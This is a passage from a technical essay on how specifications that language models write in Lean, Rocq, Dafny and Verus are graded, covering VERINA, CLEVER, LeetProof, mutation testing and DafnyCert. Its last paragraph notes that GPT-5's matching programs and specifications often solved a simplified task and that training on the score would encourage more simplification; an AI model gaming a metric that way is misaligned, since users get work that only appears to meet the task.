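At every budget, another 3.7% had a proof, 38.7% passed on the test values alone and 24.1% did not compile. At 1,000 values, the standard deviation of the unknown share across seeds was only 0.13 percentage points. The developers attribute less than 13% of cases to property-based testing, which seems to combine the 5.7% that passed with the 7.2% that remained unknown. Of the specifications the evaluator accepted at 1,000 values, about 8% had a proof, 80% passed because Lean could evaluate the test cases, and 12% depended on random values.

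The developers conclude that 1,000 random values are enough. They are right about the variables left over after substitution, the only ones this number affects. The experiment used the same test-suite inputs and outputs throughout, so it could not show whether the suite itself was large enough.

Bai and colleagues tested this by enlarging the test suite. They had a model write programs that satisfied flawed generated specifications but returned wrong outputs, then added those outputs to the tests. The average number of wrong outputs per task rose from about 13 to 1,114, and that of invalid inputs from 0.65 to 119. Scores dropped sharply, with GPT-5.5's score for correct specifications falling from 68.78% to 44.44%.

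Some of this fall may be due to flaws in the new tests. Bai and colleagues count an output as wrong if it differs from the reference program's output, which works only if each input has one correct output. If a task allows several, this rule could mark a correct output as wrong and penalise a specification for accepting it. Even so, a 24-point drop is hard to explain unless the original scores included many real false acceptances.

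Larger test suites also reduce the uncertainty from unknown verdicts, probably because one counterexample fails a specification even if its other tests remain unknown. Claude Opus 4.7 scored between 64.55% and 77.78% on the original tests, and between 45.50% and 50.26% on the enlarged suite.

### Later scores, and failures that were not failures

The best model in the original evaluation, OpenAI's o3, wrote correct specifications for 52.3% of the tasks. GPT-5.5 scored 68.78% on the same tests in May 2026, although Bai and colleagues left out the two worked examples from the original prompt.

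Problems with the evaluation kept Nair and colleagues from getting a usable success rate for a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol. They ran it on VERINA's tasks in four set-ups and got 756 results: 185 passes, 469 non-passes and 102 with no measurement. Of the non-passes, 357 involved errors in the software that ran the tests, and the other 112 lacked enough evidence to confirm a fault in the specification.

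One of these non-passes was on a task to remove duplicates from a list and sort it. GPT-5.6 Sol's postcondition required the result to have no duplicates, be strictly increasing, and have the same members as the input. The reference required an ordered rearrangement of the input with its duplicates removed. Both describe the same list, but an automatic search failed to prove them equivalent, and the recorded test scores were zero for both correct and wrong outputs. Lean had found no procedure for evaluating the postcondition, so it had not rejected anything, and the verdict in VERINA's terms should have been "unknown".

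Counting unknowns as failures is particularly unfair to stronger models. When checking whether a postcondition was too strong, the original evaluator returned "unknown" for 21.3% of Claude Opus 4.0's specifications but only 0.9% of GPT-4o-mini's. Much of GPT-4o-mini's output did not compile, but among postconditions that did, the shares were still about 29% for Opus and 3% for GPT-4o-mini. *VERINA* attributes the pattern to the more complicated logic that capable models tend to write.

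### The reference is still there

VERINA criticises CLEVER as circular because CLEVER can grade a specification only where a trusted one already exists. It presents its own mix of proofs and tests as closer to real use. The same objection applies to VERINA, because all four of its claims also refer to a reference specification, and its test labels were checked against that specification.

The two benchmarks treat a correct specification differently when the reference is faulty. CLEVER rejects it because no proof of equivalence exists. In VERINA the proof attempt also fails, but the test stage uses only the labels, so the correct specification still gets "might hold" if no test touches the fault. A specification that repeats the fault may have a proof and get the better verdict, "holds".

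This leniency depends partly on weak provers. A stronger prover could prove the negated claim by finding an input where the correct specification and the faulty reference disagree, which would change the verdict to "does not hold". The quality of the references therefore matters more as provers improve, and not all of VERINA's are correct. In *Eureka*, Ganguly, Singh and colleagues (2026) refuted one task's correctness theorem because a necessary precondition was missing.

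### When a failed proof reflects the prover

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, call the ambiguity of a failed proof "evaluation duality". They tried to measure what share of the failures came from the prover by giving it specifications they already trusted.

The study uses Rocq, a proof checker similar to Lean. The researchers wrote and reviewed specifications for all 164 HumanEval problems, then asked six language models to prove that each specification accepts known correct outputs. Each problem had about 756 of these tests, and the models had up to three attempts per proof. Gemini 3 Pro Preview did best and became the verifier for the rest of the study. It proved the first test for 75.61% of the trusted specifications, but all the tests for only 30.49%.

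The best available verifier failed about 70% of the specifications that experts had written and checked. Some of those specifications may contain mistakes, but the failed proofs that the researchers examined suggest that the prover was at fault. In one, Rocq had automatically solved two of three goals, and the model applied its proof of the first goal to the third. In others, the model could not find the right library lemma about list permutations, or large numbers made Rocq overflow its stack.

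Requiring hundreds of proofs also turns a small failure rate per test into a large chance of failing overall. If a prover had an independent 99.9% chance of succeeding on each test, it would pass all 756 only 47% of the time. Real failures are not independent, since the model reuses its first proof as a template, but the requirement is still severe.

The same verifier then graded specifications written by the models. Gemini's own specifications did best, with 46 of 164 passing (28.05%). Only 128 of the 164 compiled, and 36% of those passed, a higher rate than for the trusted specifications. That higher rate makes 28% a poor estimate of how many specifications were correct. It does not show that the models are better than the experts, because the models may have produced valid Rocq mainly on easier problems.

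Changing the prover can change a score even when the specifications stay the same. GPT-5's specifications passed 7.32% of the time with GPT-5 as the prover and 15.24% with Gemini. The style of the trusted specifications also matters, since Gemini's success rate dropped considerably when Yang and colleagues rewrote them without executable recursive functions. CLEVER requires non-computable references, which probably made its equivalence proofs harder for the same reason.

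On wrong outputs, a weak prover causes the opposite error. The verifier attempts a proof only if it first judges that the specification accepts the output, so a misjudgment or a failed proof lets a specification that is too weak pass. In this study, every specification that passed the positive tests also passed the negative ones. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that the specifications were precise. That is plausible, since the prover had already handled hundreds of cases for each specification, but each problem had only ten negative tests.

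The researchers also tried to prove full equivalence on 29 problems where both a trusted and a generated specification had passed the tests. Gemini proved both directions for 9 pairs, one direction for 3 and neither for 17. The researchers inspected those 3 pairs by hand and found them all equivalent. The prover therefore failed to fully prove at least a quarter of the equivalent pairs, and perhaps a much larger share.

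A short calculation shows how much a failed proof should count. Let r be the share of specifications that are correct, and s the probability that the prover succeeds on a correct one. It never succeeds on an incorrect one. After a failed proof, the probability that the specification is correct is

r(1 − s) / (1 − rs).

If we treat the test results as the truth, 51% of o4-mini's specifications in the VERINA experiment were correct, so r = 0.51. The provers' best result was 3.7%, so rs = 0.037 and s, the share of correct specifications that were proved, is about 0.07. With these values, the formula shows that a failed proof lowered the probability that a specification was correct only from 51% to 49%. If s were 0.97 and r stayed the same, a failed proof would lower it to 3%.

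Provers in late 2026 are much closer to the second case. By 29 October, four systems had scored 100% on Vals AI's *ProofBench* (2026), a benchmark of machine-checked mathematics proofs. Ganguly and colleagues used an open-weight model to prove 188 of VERINA's 189 programs correct against their reference specifications, typically for a few cents each. The best general model in the original evaluation had managed 4.9% in one attempt. These proofs show that programs meet their specifications, not that two specifications are equivalent, but the audit of CLEVER found the same strength in equivalence proofs, since none of the unmatched problems there was due to a missed proof.

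A strong prover also reduces the need to interpret failed proof attempts. The evaluator can try to prove both the claim and its negation, and fail the specification only if it proves the negation. Ganguly and colleagues' remaining VERINA task ended with a proof of the negation, which showed that the fault was in the reference.

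## Random testing of specifications: LeetProof

CLEVER and VERINA can grade a specification only if a reference specification already exists. LeetProof, a system by Yueyang Feng, Ilya Sergey of the National University of Singapore, and others, tests a new specification without one. Given an English description, a language model writes a Lean specification and a few test cases, each an input with its intended output. Before the model writes any program, LeetProof looks for conflicts between the specification and the test cases and sends any counterexample back to the model for correction.

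NUS Computing's *Associate Professor Ilya Sergey and Team Win Distinguished Paper Award at CAV* describes LeetProof as a first step towards AI-assisted algorithm discovery, in which an AI proposes programs and Lean rejects the incorrect ones. If the specification is too weak, Lean can also accept incorrect programs.

Another way to use test cases, described by Swamy and Lahiri (2026) in *Spotting Specification Gaps with Small Proof-Oriented Tests*, is to have a verifier prove that the specification forces the expected output. LeetProof's developers tried this in Lean, where automatic solvers can handle fewer of the proofs. Feng (2026) reports in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Property-Based Testing for Validating Formal Specifications* that a budget more than sufficient for dozens of these proofs in Dafny barely covers three or four in Lean. Yang and colleagues had similar trouble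 in Rocq, where their best prover usually failed to prove all the tests even for trusted specifications. Random testing avoids this problem because it only tries to refute a specification.

### Three checks for each test case

Take a specification with precondition P and postcondition Q, and a test case with input i and intended output o. LeetProof makes three checks:

- **Input check:** P(i) holds.
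- **Acceptance check:** Q(i, o) holds.
- **Uniqueness check:** for every o′ ≠ o, Q(i, o′) does not hold.

If the test case is correct, a failed input check means the precondition excludes a valid input, and a failed acceptance check means the postcondition is too strong. A failed uniqueness check means the postcondition is too weak, provided the task has only one correct output for that input.

The input and acceptance checks each concern one concrete case, so Lean can usually evaluate them directly. The uniqueness check usually covers infinitely many outputs, so LeetProof uses the Plausible library to search for a wrong output that the postcondition accepts. LeetProof generates its own wrong outputs, whereas VERINA's test stage relies on a fixed list.

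One of the developers' examples comes from the programming-puzzle site LeetCode. The task is to return true if an array is a rotation of a sorted array, and false otherwise. The array [3,4,5,1,2] qualifies, because it is [1,2,3,4,5] with the first two entries moved to the end. In simplified form, the first line below is the right postcondition for a result r, and the second contains a small slip:

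```
r = true ↔ some rotation of the array is sorted    -- right
r = true → some rotation of the array is sorted    -- too weak
```

The second line does not restrict when r may be false, so a program that always returns false satisfies it on every array, and a verifier would certify that program.

On the test case [3,4,5,1,2] with intended output true, the faulty postcondition passes the acceptance check because a sorted rotation exists. The uniqueness check then tries the only other output, false. The postcondition accepts that too, so the check fails and the model gets a counterexample.

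However, only a test case whose intended output is true exposes this error. For [2,1,3,4] the intended output is false, and the faulty postcondition passes all three checks because it accepts false and rejects true, since none of the four rotations is sorted. If the arrow pointed the other way, only a test case whose intended output is false would expose the error.

### Wrong outputs that look like right ones

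When the output is true or false, there is only one wrong output to try. For lists, strings and numbers there are many, so LeetProof has to choose which to try, and it starts with random ones.

Random outputs are enough to expose a fault in one of Feng's examples, a postcondition for sorting. It requires the result to be in ascending order and is meant to require every entry of the input to occur equally often in the result, but it does not forbid extra entries. For the empty list, Plausible soon tries [0], which the postcondition accepts. The printed formula has a second fault that Feng does not mention. Its counting clause starts at position 1, but Lean numbers positions from 0, so nothing requires the first entry of the input to appear in the result. For [3,1,2], the formula accepts [1,2].

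When the postcondition fixes more of the output's form, random outputs rarely match that form. CLEVER's problem 79 asks for a number in binary with "db" at each end, so 32 becomes "db100000db". A wrong string can expose a fault in the postcondition's check on the digits only if it begins and ends with "db". If a generator picked each character at random from the 95 printable ASCII characters, about one string in 81 million would have "db" at both ends.

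LeetProof therefore also makes small changes to the intended output, a technique borrowed from fuzz testing. The output's type determines which changes are possible:

| Type of output | Changes |
|---|---|
| True or false | Flip the value |
| Numbers and characters | Add or subtract a small amount; integers can also change sign |
| Pairs | Change one component, or swap the two if they have the same type |
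| Lists, arrays and strings | Change, delete or insert an entry |

For nested types, such as an array of arrays, LeetProof applies the rules again at the inner level.

These mutations quickly expose the fault in problem 79. The reference turns each character into a digit by subtracting the character code of "0". The slash comes just before "0", so the subtraction should give −1, but subtraction on Lean's natural numbers stops at 0. The slash therefore counts as a zero, and the reference accepts "db1/0000db" for 32. Five of the ten characters in the correct output, "db100000db", are zeros, and lowering the code of any of them by one gives a slash. A mutation that picks one character at random and moves its code up or down by one therefore produces an accepted wrong output one time in four.

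The fault is broader than this counterexample, because the reference does not require the digits to be 0 or 1. The character code of "P" is 32 more than that of "0", so the reference also accepts "dbPdb" as the binary form of 32. Excluding only the slash would not fix this. A counterexample is good evidence that a specification is wrong, but whoever repairs it still has to work out the general cause.

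Mutation works because the wrong outputs that a faulty specification accepts tend to resemble right ones, but sometimes the nearest is more than one change away. Suppose a postcondition for sorting requires only that the result be ascending and have the same length and sum as the input. For [3,1,2], it would accept [1,1,4] as well as the correct output, [1,2,3]. Any single change to [1,2,3] alters the length or the sum, so the postcondition rejects the result. Finding [1,1,4] takes a second change or a lucky random draw, which is a good reason to use both mutation and random generation.

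### When the formula says that something exists

The right postcondition for the rotated array is hard to test randomly because it requires "some rotation" to be sorted. One sorted rotation is enough to satisfy it, but Lean can only show that it fails by ruling out every rotation, and a random search that finds no sorted rotation does not do that.

For [2,1,3,4], the solution is to try all four rotations. LeetProof generalises this by searching the formula for an inequality that limits the variable, such as k < 4, where k is the number of places rotated. It uses Lean to prove that the limit holds, then tries every value within it. The proof is necessary because a search that stopped too early could miss the only value that works.

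VERINA's evaluator instead tests the negation of such statements. This can confirm that a suitable value exists but cannot show that none does. A search through a finite range can show whether one exists in that range.

Many formulas contain an implicit existence claim. The developers give the example "if every entry of an array is at least 0, then so is the sum". This is equivalent to "some entry is negative, or the sum is at least 0". The position of the negative entry must be less than the array's length, so LeetProof can try each position. Statements about arrays very often have limits of this kind, so the method is useful even though it can't handle existence claims in general.

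### How accurate were the specifications?

LeetProof's developers tested its specification writing on 188 of VERINA's 189 tasks. They left out one whose reference uses a custom data structure. For each task, they asked Aristotle, an AI system that finds Lean proofs, to prove the generated specification equivalent to the reference. Where no proof emerged, they read both specifications and decided what accounted for the difference:

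| Outcome | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Proved equivalent to the reference | 150 |
| Reference at fault | 16 |
| Preconditions differ, but both are acceptable | 14 |
| Description has several defensible readings | 3 |
| Generated postcondition has an unstated extra requirement | 2 |
| Generated specification is wrong | 3 |

The developers count the last two rows, 5 of the 188 specifications, as deviations from the intended meaning. They report an accuracy of 97.4%, though 183 out of 188 is closer to 97.3%. They also report that 89.9% of the specifications are correct or defensible, without counting the 14 with different preconditions as either.

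Lean checked only the 150 equivalence proofs, which cover 79.8% of the tasks. The rest of the accuracy figure depends on LeetProof's developers' own judgement of 33 specifications that their system wrote. VERINA's developers partly support that judgement, having acknowledged and corrected 15 of the 16 faulty references, with the last still under review. Their corrections confirm that those 15 references were wrong, but don't establish that LeetProof's versions were correct.

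The 14 preconditions that differ from the reference are harder to assess. The developers say that the differences do not affect the correctness of the resulting programs. That is true if LeetProof's precondition is broader than the reference's, but if any of the 14 were narrower, a program could satisfy LeetProof's specification and still fail on a required input.

An LLM judge passed seven specifications that the developers counted as deviations. Random testing then caught two of these, leaving the five in the last two rows. It also found that one specification the judge had passed had test cases that violated its own precondition. These are real gains from a check that takes little effort. But seven errors are too few to estimate a catch rate reliably, since the 95% confidence interval for two out of seven runs from 4% to 71%.

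Two of the five specifications that still had errors were too strong because they added requirements, such as a rule for breaking ties. According to the developers, the other three were also too strong, but only in edge cases. One mistake was applying an input limit to the output. The test cases happened to meet these extra requirements, so the specifications passed the acceptance check.

This is expected, because LeetProof tries many wrong outputs for each test input and so has many chances to find that a postcondition is too weak. It tries only one right output per input, so it catches a postcondition that is too strong only if a person or model thought of a test case that exposes it.

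### Faults in VERINA and CLEVER

The developers also ran the three checks on the reference specifications in VERINA and CLEVER, using the benchmarks' own test cases and no language model. They found 13 problems in VERINA and 18 in CLEVER within a day on one laptop.

Testing found the 13 flawed specifications in VERINA in only 9 minutes. Equivalence checking with Aristotle took about 8 hours, though part of that may have been queueing, since the developers mention long waits due to high demand. It also needed a second specification to compare with each reference. But it helped bring the total for VERINA to 16, of which the developers classify 12 as too weak and 4 as otherwise incorrect.

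One of the faulty references is for VERINA's Basic 46, which asks for the last position of a given number in a sorted array, or −1 if the number is absent. In simplified form, the postcondition has two clauses for the result r:

```
r ≥ 0  → the entry at r is the number, and no later entry is
r = -1 → no entry is the number
```

Neither clause applies when r is −2, so the postcondition accepts −2 for every array and every number, and a program that always returned −2 would satisfy the reference. The right answer for an absent number is −1, and one of LeetProof's mutations subtracts 1 from the right answer, which gives −2. VERINA's developers had confirmed that their references reject all the wrong outputs in the test suite, so −2 can't have been among the wrong outputs for this task.

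Adding 1 to the right answer exposes another fault. An empty array has no entry at position 0, but the Lean operation in this reference returns a default value of 0 for a missing integer. If the program is searching for the number 0, the postcondition therefore accepts position 0 as the answer. Feng fixes both faults by requiring r to be at least −1 and less than the array's length.

In the task Basic 97, a program must replace one entry of an array with 60. The reference specification didn't require the result to have the same length as the input. LeetProof exposed this fault by adding an extra entry to the end of the correct answer, which the specification accepted.

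CLEVER was harder to test because its specifications don't separate preconditions from postconditions. The developers wrote a script to separate them, which worked for 104 of the 161 specifications. The 18 problems are therefore 17% of those tested. The published rate of 11.2% is lower because it is calculated from all 161.

Of the 18, the developers list 16 as specifications that are too weak and one as a possibly incorrect specification. Sosso and colleagues also found 14 of these 17 specifications faulty. The remaining one is an error in CLEVER's reference program for problem 9. The developers had used reference programs, where available, to compute intended outputs for random inputs. The specification for problem 9 rejected the program's output on one of these inputs, so either the specification or the program could have been wrong. The program is meant to compute the largest entry so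 far at each position of a list, but it starts its running maximum at 0, so for [−3,−1] it returns [0,0] instead of [−3,−1].

Feng argues that random testing deserves a larger role with specifications than with programs. No method can guarantee that a specification matches what a person meant, so every option is imperfect, and testing takes by far the least effort. I think this is right when there is no trusted reference. If a good one exists, an equivalence proof covers inputs that nobody thought to test, including the edge cases where LeetProof's remaining errors occurred.

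Once a specification passes the tests, LeetProof writes a program in Velvet, a language embedded in Lean, and then tries to prove it correct. With GPT-5.2 and a budget of $5 per problem for programs and proofs, it fully proved programs for 28 of 50 LeetCode problems, compared with 17 when the same model wrote ordinary Lean programs directly. Both sets of programs used the same specifications, so the comparison does not measure the quality of the specifications. The developers also tried replacing the earlier tests with proof attempts, and found that this cost far more, even for simple tasks.

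### What the checks cannot see

The uniqueness check assumes each input has one correct output, but many tasks allow several. For example, one step of quicksort splits a list into entries below and above a chosen value, and the entries within each part can be in any order. If that value is 3, both [1,2,5,4] and [2,1,4,5] are correct for the input [5,1,4,2]. If the test case lists the first as the expected output, the uniqueness check treats the second as wrong and reports a good specification as too weak.

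A model that receives this report may well add a requirement about order, which would make the specification too strong. The specification would then pass all three checks. This risk is not only theoretical, since LeetProof's developers attribute the two specifications with extra requirements to a preference for specifications that allow only one output. CLEVER's problem 30 raises the same difficulty because its reference does not fix the order of the output. LeetProof's developers list that reference as too weak, while Sosso and colleagues accept it.

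Feng suggests replacing uniqueness with a looser condition, such as requiring any two accepted outputs to be equivalent in a sense the user defines. For the quicksort step, two outputs could count as equivalent if each part contains the same entries. This would prevent the false alarm, but it would still not show that the specification accepts all the right outputs, because the acceptance check tries only the output in the test case.

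The checks miss some faults because the same language model writes both the specification and the test cases, and it may misread the description the same way each time. In the earlier request to remove duplicates from [1,2,3,2,4], the user may want [1,2,3,4] while the model's test case gives [1,3,4]. A specification that accepts only [1,3,4] for this input passes all three checks. Feng notes that a person can review the test cases, which are much easier to read than a formula. A reviewer who noticed the missing 2 would catch this mistake.

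LeetProof's checks also miss preconditions that admit invalid inputs. The input check tests only whether the precondition holds on inputs that are meant to be valid, so a precondition that is always true will pass. VERINA's tests include invalid inputs for some tasks, but none of LeetProof's three checks uses them.

LeetProof misses other faults because Lean cannot evaluate the formula. For example, a postcondition for the length r of the longest increasing subsequence of a list should say that some increasing subsequence has length r and that none is longer. If the model leaves out the first part and writes the second as a condition on every possible list of integers, the postcondition for [3,1,2] accepts 7 as well as the right answer, 2. To report 7 as a counterexample, LeetProof would have to confirm that no increasing subsequence is longer than 7. This is true because the list has only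 three entries, but trying random lists will never confirm it, and the condition has no inequality on a number that would limit the search.

The checks can also miss errors that appear only on rare inputs, because they use only the inputs in the test cases. Suppose a function should decide whether a year is a leap year, and the specification requires the result to be true exactly when the year is divisible by 4. This is wrong for years such as 1900, which are divisible by 100 but not by 400. If the test cases are 2023 and 2024, the specification passes all three checks. Trying more outputs in the uniqueness check doesn't help, because it still tests only those two years.

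If a trusted program can compute the right answers, a tester can also draw years at random. Only 3 years in every 400 expose the fault, so 100 draws, the default in Plausible according to the library's documentation, *Plausible.Tactic*, would find it about 53% of the time. Like QuickCheck, Plausible does not count inputs that fail a condition, so a strict precondition makes some inputs even harder to reach. For example, only 1 in 120 random arrays of five different numbers is in ascending order. When Plausible finds no counterexample, it acts like Lean's "admit" command, which lets a user continue as if the statement had a proof.

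Finally, a specification can accept exactly the right outputs and still be poor. "The result is whatever merge sort returns" is correct for sorting and passes every check, but it describes a particular algorithm, and a reader learns little from it about what sorting means. No test of inputs and outputs can detect this fault, so Feng suggests restricting the operations a specification may use.

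## Proving tests and mutating specifications in Dafny and Verus

LeetProof uses random testing to check specifications partly because proofs take so much work in Lean, where a model usually has to write out steps that Dafny's solver finds automatically. In Dafny and Verus, a tester can therefore often prove that a specification accepts a given correct output and rejects a given wrong one. These proofs don't require a program, and they work for many formulas that a computer can't evaluate directly, such as a condition on every integer.

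### A test as a solver query

Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, tried this on a collection of 153 Dafny specifications that other researchers had labelled by hand as wrong, weak or strong. One of them is the earlier specification for the common elements of two arrays, which has "implies" where it needs "if and only if". A test for it has the arrays [3,4,5,6] and [5,7,4,10] and the correct result [4,5]. Lahiri's tool keeps the specification, removes the program and puts the expected result in its place:

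```
a = [3,4,5,6],  b = [5,7,4,10]
result := [4,5]
prove: every entry of result is in a and in b
prove: no two entries of result are equal
```

To prove a line, Dafny gives its solver the negation, and the solver searches for values that make the negation true. For the first line, such a value would be an entry of [4,5] that is missing from a or b. Both arrays contain 4 and 5, so no such entry exists and the line holds. The second line also holds, so the specification accepts [4,5].

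The tool then repeats the query with up to five wrong results per test. With [6], the proof of the first line fails because 6 is not in b. With [4], both lines hold, so the specification accepts an incomplete answer. The specification rejected only 60% of the wrong results. The corrected version rejects [4] because 5 is missing.

A failed proof is not conclusive evidence that the specification rejects an output, because solvers also fail to prove some true statements. Lahiri replies that the tool tries wrong outputs only after the solver has proved all the correct ones. The query for a wrong output differs from the query for a correct one in a single concrete value, so the solver should need much the same reasoning for both. This is plausible, but Lahiri offers it as a conjecture.

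The tool could handle 64 of the 153 specifications. Many of the others failed because the tool could not parse them, but some failed in the solver. For example, the solver has to consider every smaller number to show that 97 is prime, but by default it doesn't try them all. Recursive definitions cause similar trouble because Dafny unfolds them only a few steps, while a function that counts the true values in an array needs one step per entry. Running the specification as a program, as the Verus-SpecGym benchmark does, can avoid these solver problems.

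The scores for the 64 specifications mostly agreed with the human labels. With a few exceptions, specifications labelled strong rejected more than 66% of the wrong outputs and those labelled weak rejected fewer. One exception was a specification for the largest difference between two entries of a list, which required the result to be at least as large as every difference but did not require it to equal one of them. Some tests were wrong. One gave the cube of 5 as 25, so a correct specification failed it.

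### Changing the specification or the program

Mutation testing evaluates a set of tests by making small, deliberate changes to a program and running the tests on each changed version, called a mutant. A mutant survives if every test still passes. In formal verification, the verifier takes the place of the tests, and a researcher can change either the program or the specification.

In 2024, Goldweber, Yu and colleagues published *IronSpec*, a tool for Dafny that mutates the specification and leaves the program and its proof unchanged. If the proof still passes with a stronger postcondition, the program does more than the original specification requires, and a developer has to decide whether the difference matters. The tool discards mutants that are equivalent to the original or weaker, since the proof would pass for those anyway, and it discards vacuous ones. For preconditions, it looks for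 weaker mutants instead.

IronSpec also includes a quick check of the specification's text and a method for writing test proofs by hand, much like Lahiri's. The text check flags, for example, a postcondition that never mentions the input. Goldweber and colleagues applied mutation, the text check and test proofs to six open-source verified systems and found ten specification faults, which the systems' developers confirmed. The text check first pointed to five of the faults, test proofs to three, and mutation to two. Across all 14 specifications in the study, which included small ones with planted faults, 61 mutants survived. The researchers judged 13 of these to be false alarms, where the specification was deliberately looser than the program.

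Several of the faults would have allowed absurd programs. The specification of an Amazon encryption library accepted an encryption function that returns a single zero byte for every input. A verified file server's specification allowed two of its operations to return an error every time. In a consensus protocol from the Ethereum ecosystem, the specification restricted attackers too much in one respect and too little in two others, and the three faults cancelled out. When the researchers removed the excessive restriction, the protocol's safety proof failed.

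*MutDafny* (Amaral, Mendes and Campos, 2025) mutates the program instead of the specification. In the common-elements program, a loop goes through the first array and adds each shared entry to the result. A mutant that omits the adding step always returns an empty list, yet Dafny still accepts it. IronSpec's mutation could easily miss this fault in the specification. The original program satisfies the corrected specification, but proving this requires an additional loop invariant, a statement that holds on every pass through the loop. The existing proof lacks that invariant, so verification against the stronger specification fails.

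The drawback of mutating programs is that many mutants behave exactly like the original. Changing "i < n" to "i ≠ n" in a loop that counts up from 0 to n doesn't change the result, so this mutant survives under any specification.

MutDafny has 40 kinds of change, of which 30 come from tools for other languages and 10 from past bug fixes in Dafny projects. On 794 Dafny programs it produced 118,458 mutants, and 30,459 survived. Amaral and colleagues reviewed 284 survivors from 24 randomly chosen files, all in methods that had a postcondition:

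| Finding | Mutants |
|---|---|
| Pointed to a specification that was too weak | 77 |
| Behaved like the original program | 157 |
| Unclear | 50 |

The 77 mutants came from only five faulty specifications. Three of these, including the common-elements specification, were for array tasks and were missing the same direction. Another, for inserting a value into a search tree, required the result to be a valid search tree but did not require it to contain the new value. The review took one person eight hours. At that rate, reviewing all 11,035 surviving mutants in methods with postconditions would take about 310 hours, so surviving mutants are useful hints but slow to follow up.

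### Whether the specification determines the answer

*VeriEquivBench* (Zeng, Che and colleagues, 2025) replaces individual tests with one proof about all inputs. For its equivalence score, Dafny must prove that the program satisfies the specification and that the specification allows no output except the program's. This requires no reference specification or list of wrong outputs.

Their example for the second proof is a function that returns the larger of two integers a and b, with the postcondition "the result is at least a". In simplified form, Dafny receives this:

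```
assume: m ≥ a          -- m is any output the specification accepts
v := Max(a, b)
prove: m = v
```

The proof fails because, for a = 1 and b = 2, the program returns 2 but m could be 1 or 7. With the full postcondition, which also requires the result to be at least b and to equal a or b, m can only be 2. This is LeetProof's uniqueness check, but proved for every valid input instead of tested on a few.

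Many published specifications fail. In three earlier Dafny collections, 76% of the programs in Dafny-Synthesis, 61% in CloverBench and 43% in DafnyBench earned the score. Overly weak specifications are only one of several causes of these failures.

Some tasks allow more than one answer. A Dafny-Synthesis specification for finding the even numbers in an array fails because it does not fix their order, although the task may not need one. Lahiri had considered requiring specifications to allow only one output, but rejected the idea because even the corrected common-elements specification accepts both [4,5] and [5,4].

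The solver can also fail on a specification that does determine the answer. *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a method that squares every entry of an array. Its specification allows only one result, but Zeng and colleagues' test doesn't establish that the arbitrary array existed before the call to the program. Dafny therefore discards the assumptions about the array's contents, and the proof fails.

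### Evidence for either verdict: DafnyCert

DafnyCert aims to produce evidence whatever the answer is. Silva and colleagues call a specification strong if it allows exactly one output for every valid input, and weak if it allows several outputs for some valid input. A weak specification is not necessarily too weak, because all the outputs it allows may be right.

The tool works as follows:

1. It writes a small Dafny method that calls the program twice on equal copies of an arbitrary valid input and asserts that the two outputs are equal. Dafny reasons about a call only through the specification, so a proof of this assertion means that the specification allows at most one output. The program's own proof shows that it allows at least one.
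2. If that proof fails, the tool makes mutants of the program with an extended version of MutDafny and keeps those that Dafny verifies.
3. It runs the original and the surviving mutants on up to 200 valid inputs, which it generates with Hypothesis, a property-based testing library for Python.
4. If the outputs differ on some input, the specification is weak, because Dafny has proved that both programs satisfy it.

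An example of the second kind of result is a LeetCode task to find the fewest rungs to add to a ladder so that no step exceeds a given distance. VeriEquivBench labels the specification strong, but it requires only that the answer is not negative, so a mutant that returns 0 for every ladder satisfies it. For a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the original program returns 462. The mutant and this input form a certificate that anyone can check by running Dafny.

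Random sampling only helps to find the certificate. The certificate depends on two proofs that cover all valid inputs and on one pair of runs, so it is much stronger evidence than a surviving mutant. A certificate of strength also covers every valid input, but it assumes that at least one exists. The tool checks for a contradictory precondition, which would rule out every input, but Dafny may fail to detect one.

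Silva and colleagues ran DafnyCert on 3,910 verified methods, 218 from Dafny-Synthesis and 3,692 from VeriEquivBench. It certified 3,570 of them (91.3%), 515 as strong and 3,055 as weak, in 58 hours of computing. They completed four of the remaining 340 by hand, and an agent running Claude Sonnet 5 completed the other 336 for about $90. The agent's certificates had to pass the same validator, so the results don't depend on trusting the agent.

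| | Certified by the tool | Certified in the end |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 515 | 587 |
| Weak | 3,055 | 3,323 |

VeriEquivBench includes many incomplete specifications on purpose, because programs are easier to verify against them, so the large share of weak specifications can't be used to estimate how often models write them. Of the 431 weak specifications in one sample, 69% were so weak that they accepted a program that ignores the task and returns default values, such as 0 or an empty list, on an input where the original program returned something else.

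Existing labels were unreliable. Among VeriEquivBench files with a single method, 252 of the 359 specifications labelled strong were weak. The label records only which step of the benchmark's pipeline produced the specification, and some specifications labelled strong have no postcondition. The rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower than this 70%, because DafnyCert's dataset contains only methods that Dafny could verify, and empty specifications are the easiest to verify. Human labels were more accurate on Dafny-Synthesis, where 19 of the 185 specifications labelled strong were weak. Some of those 19 may be harmless if the task allows several answers.

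A surviving mutant is poor evidence that a specification is weak. DafnyCert had no certificate for 324 of the methods it could not settle, but it could still count their surviving mutants. Treating any survivor as a sign of weakness would wrongly flag 61 of the 72 strong specifications in this group, because each of the 61 had mutants that behaved like the original.

Proofs of strength failed mostly because they needed induction, which Dafny's solver does not do by itself. Searches for weakness often failed for lack of valid inputs, as in QuickCheck's early tests on ordered lists. DafnyCert reduces this problem by building inputs to fit common preconditions, for example by sorting an array that must be ordered. This raised the share of methods with at least one valid input from 87.8% to 96.4%.

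### When code and specification share a mistake

Neither the equivalence score nor a DafnyCert certificate depends on the English description. A program that always returns 0 exactly matches the postcondition "the result is 0", whatever the task was. If a model misreads a task and writes both the program and the specification from that misreading, the two will agree.

Zeng and colleagues document such a case. The task was to count the ways of arranging N players in a tournament bracket. The generated program returns 2^(N−1), as the specification requires, which gives 4 for three players. But there are six ways to put three players in three places, or three if swapping two opponents makes no difference, so 4 is wrong on either reading. The program still passed 85% of the tests a model had written for the task.

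On VeriEquivBench's newly composed problems, GPT-5 had the highest rate of matching programs and specifications, at 2.65% with four attempts per problem, but Zeng and colleagues found that these matches often solved a simplified version of the task. Training a model to maximise this score would encourage it to simplify more, since simple programs are the easiest to specify completely.

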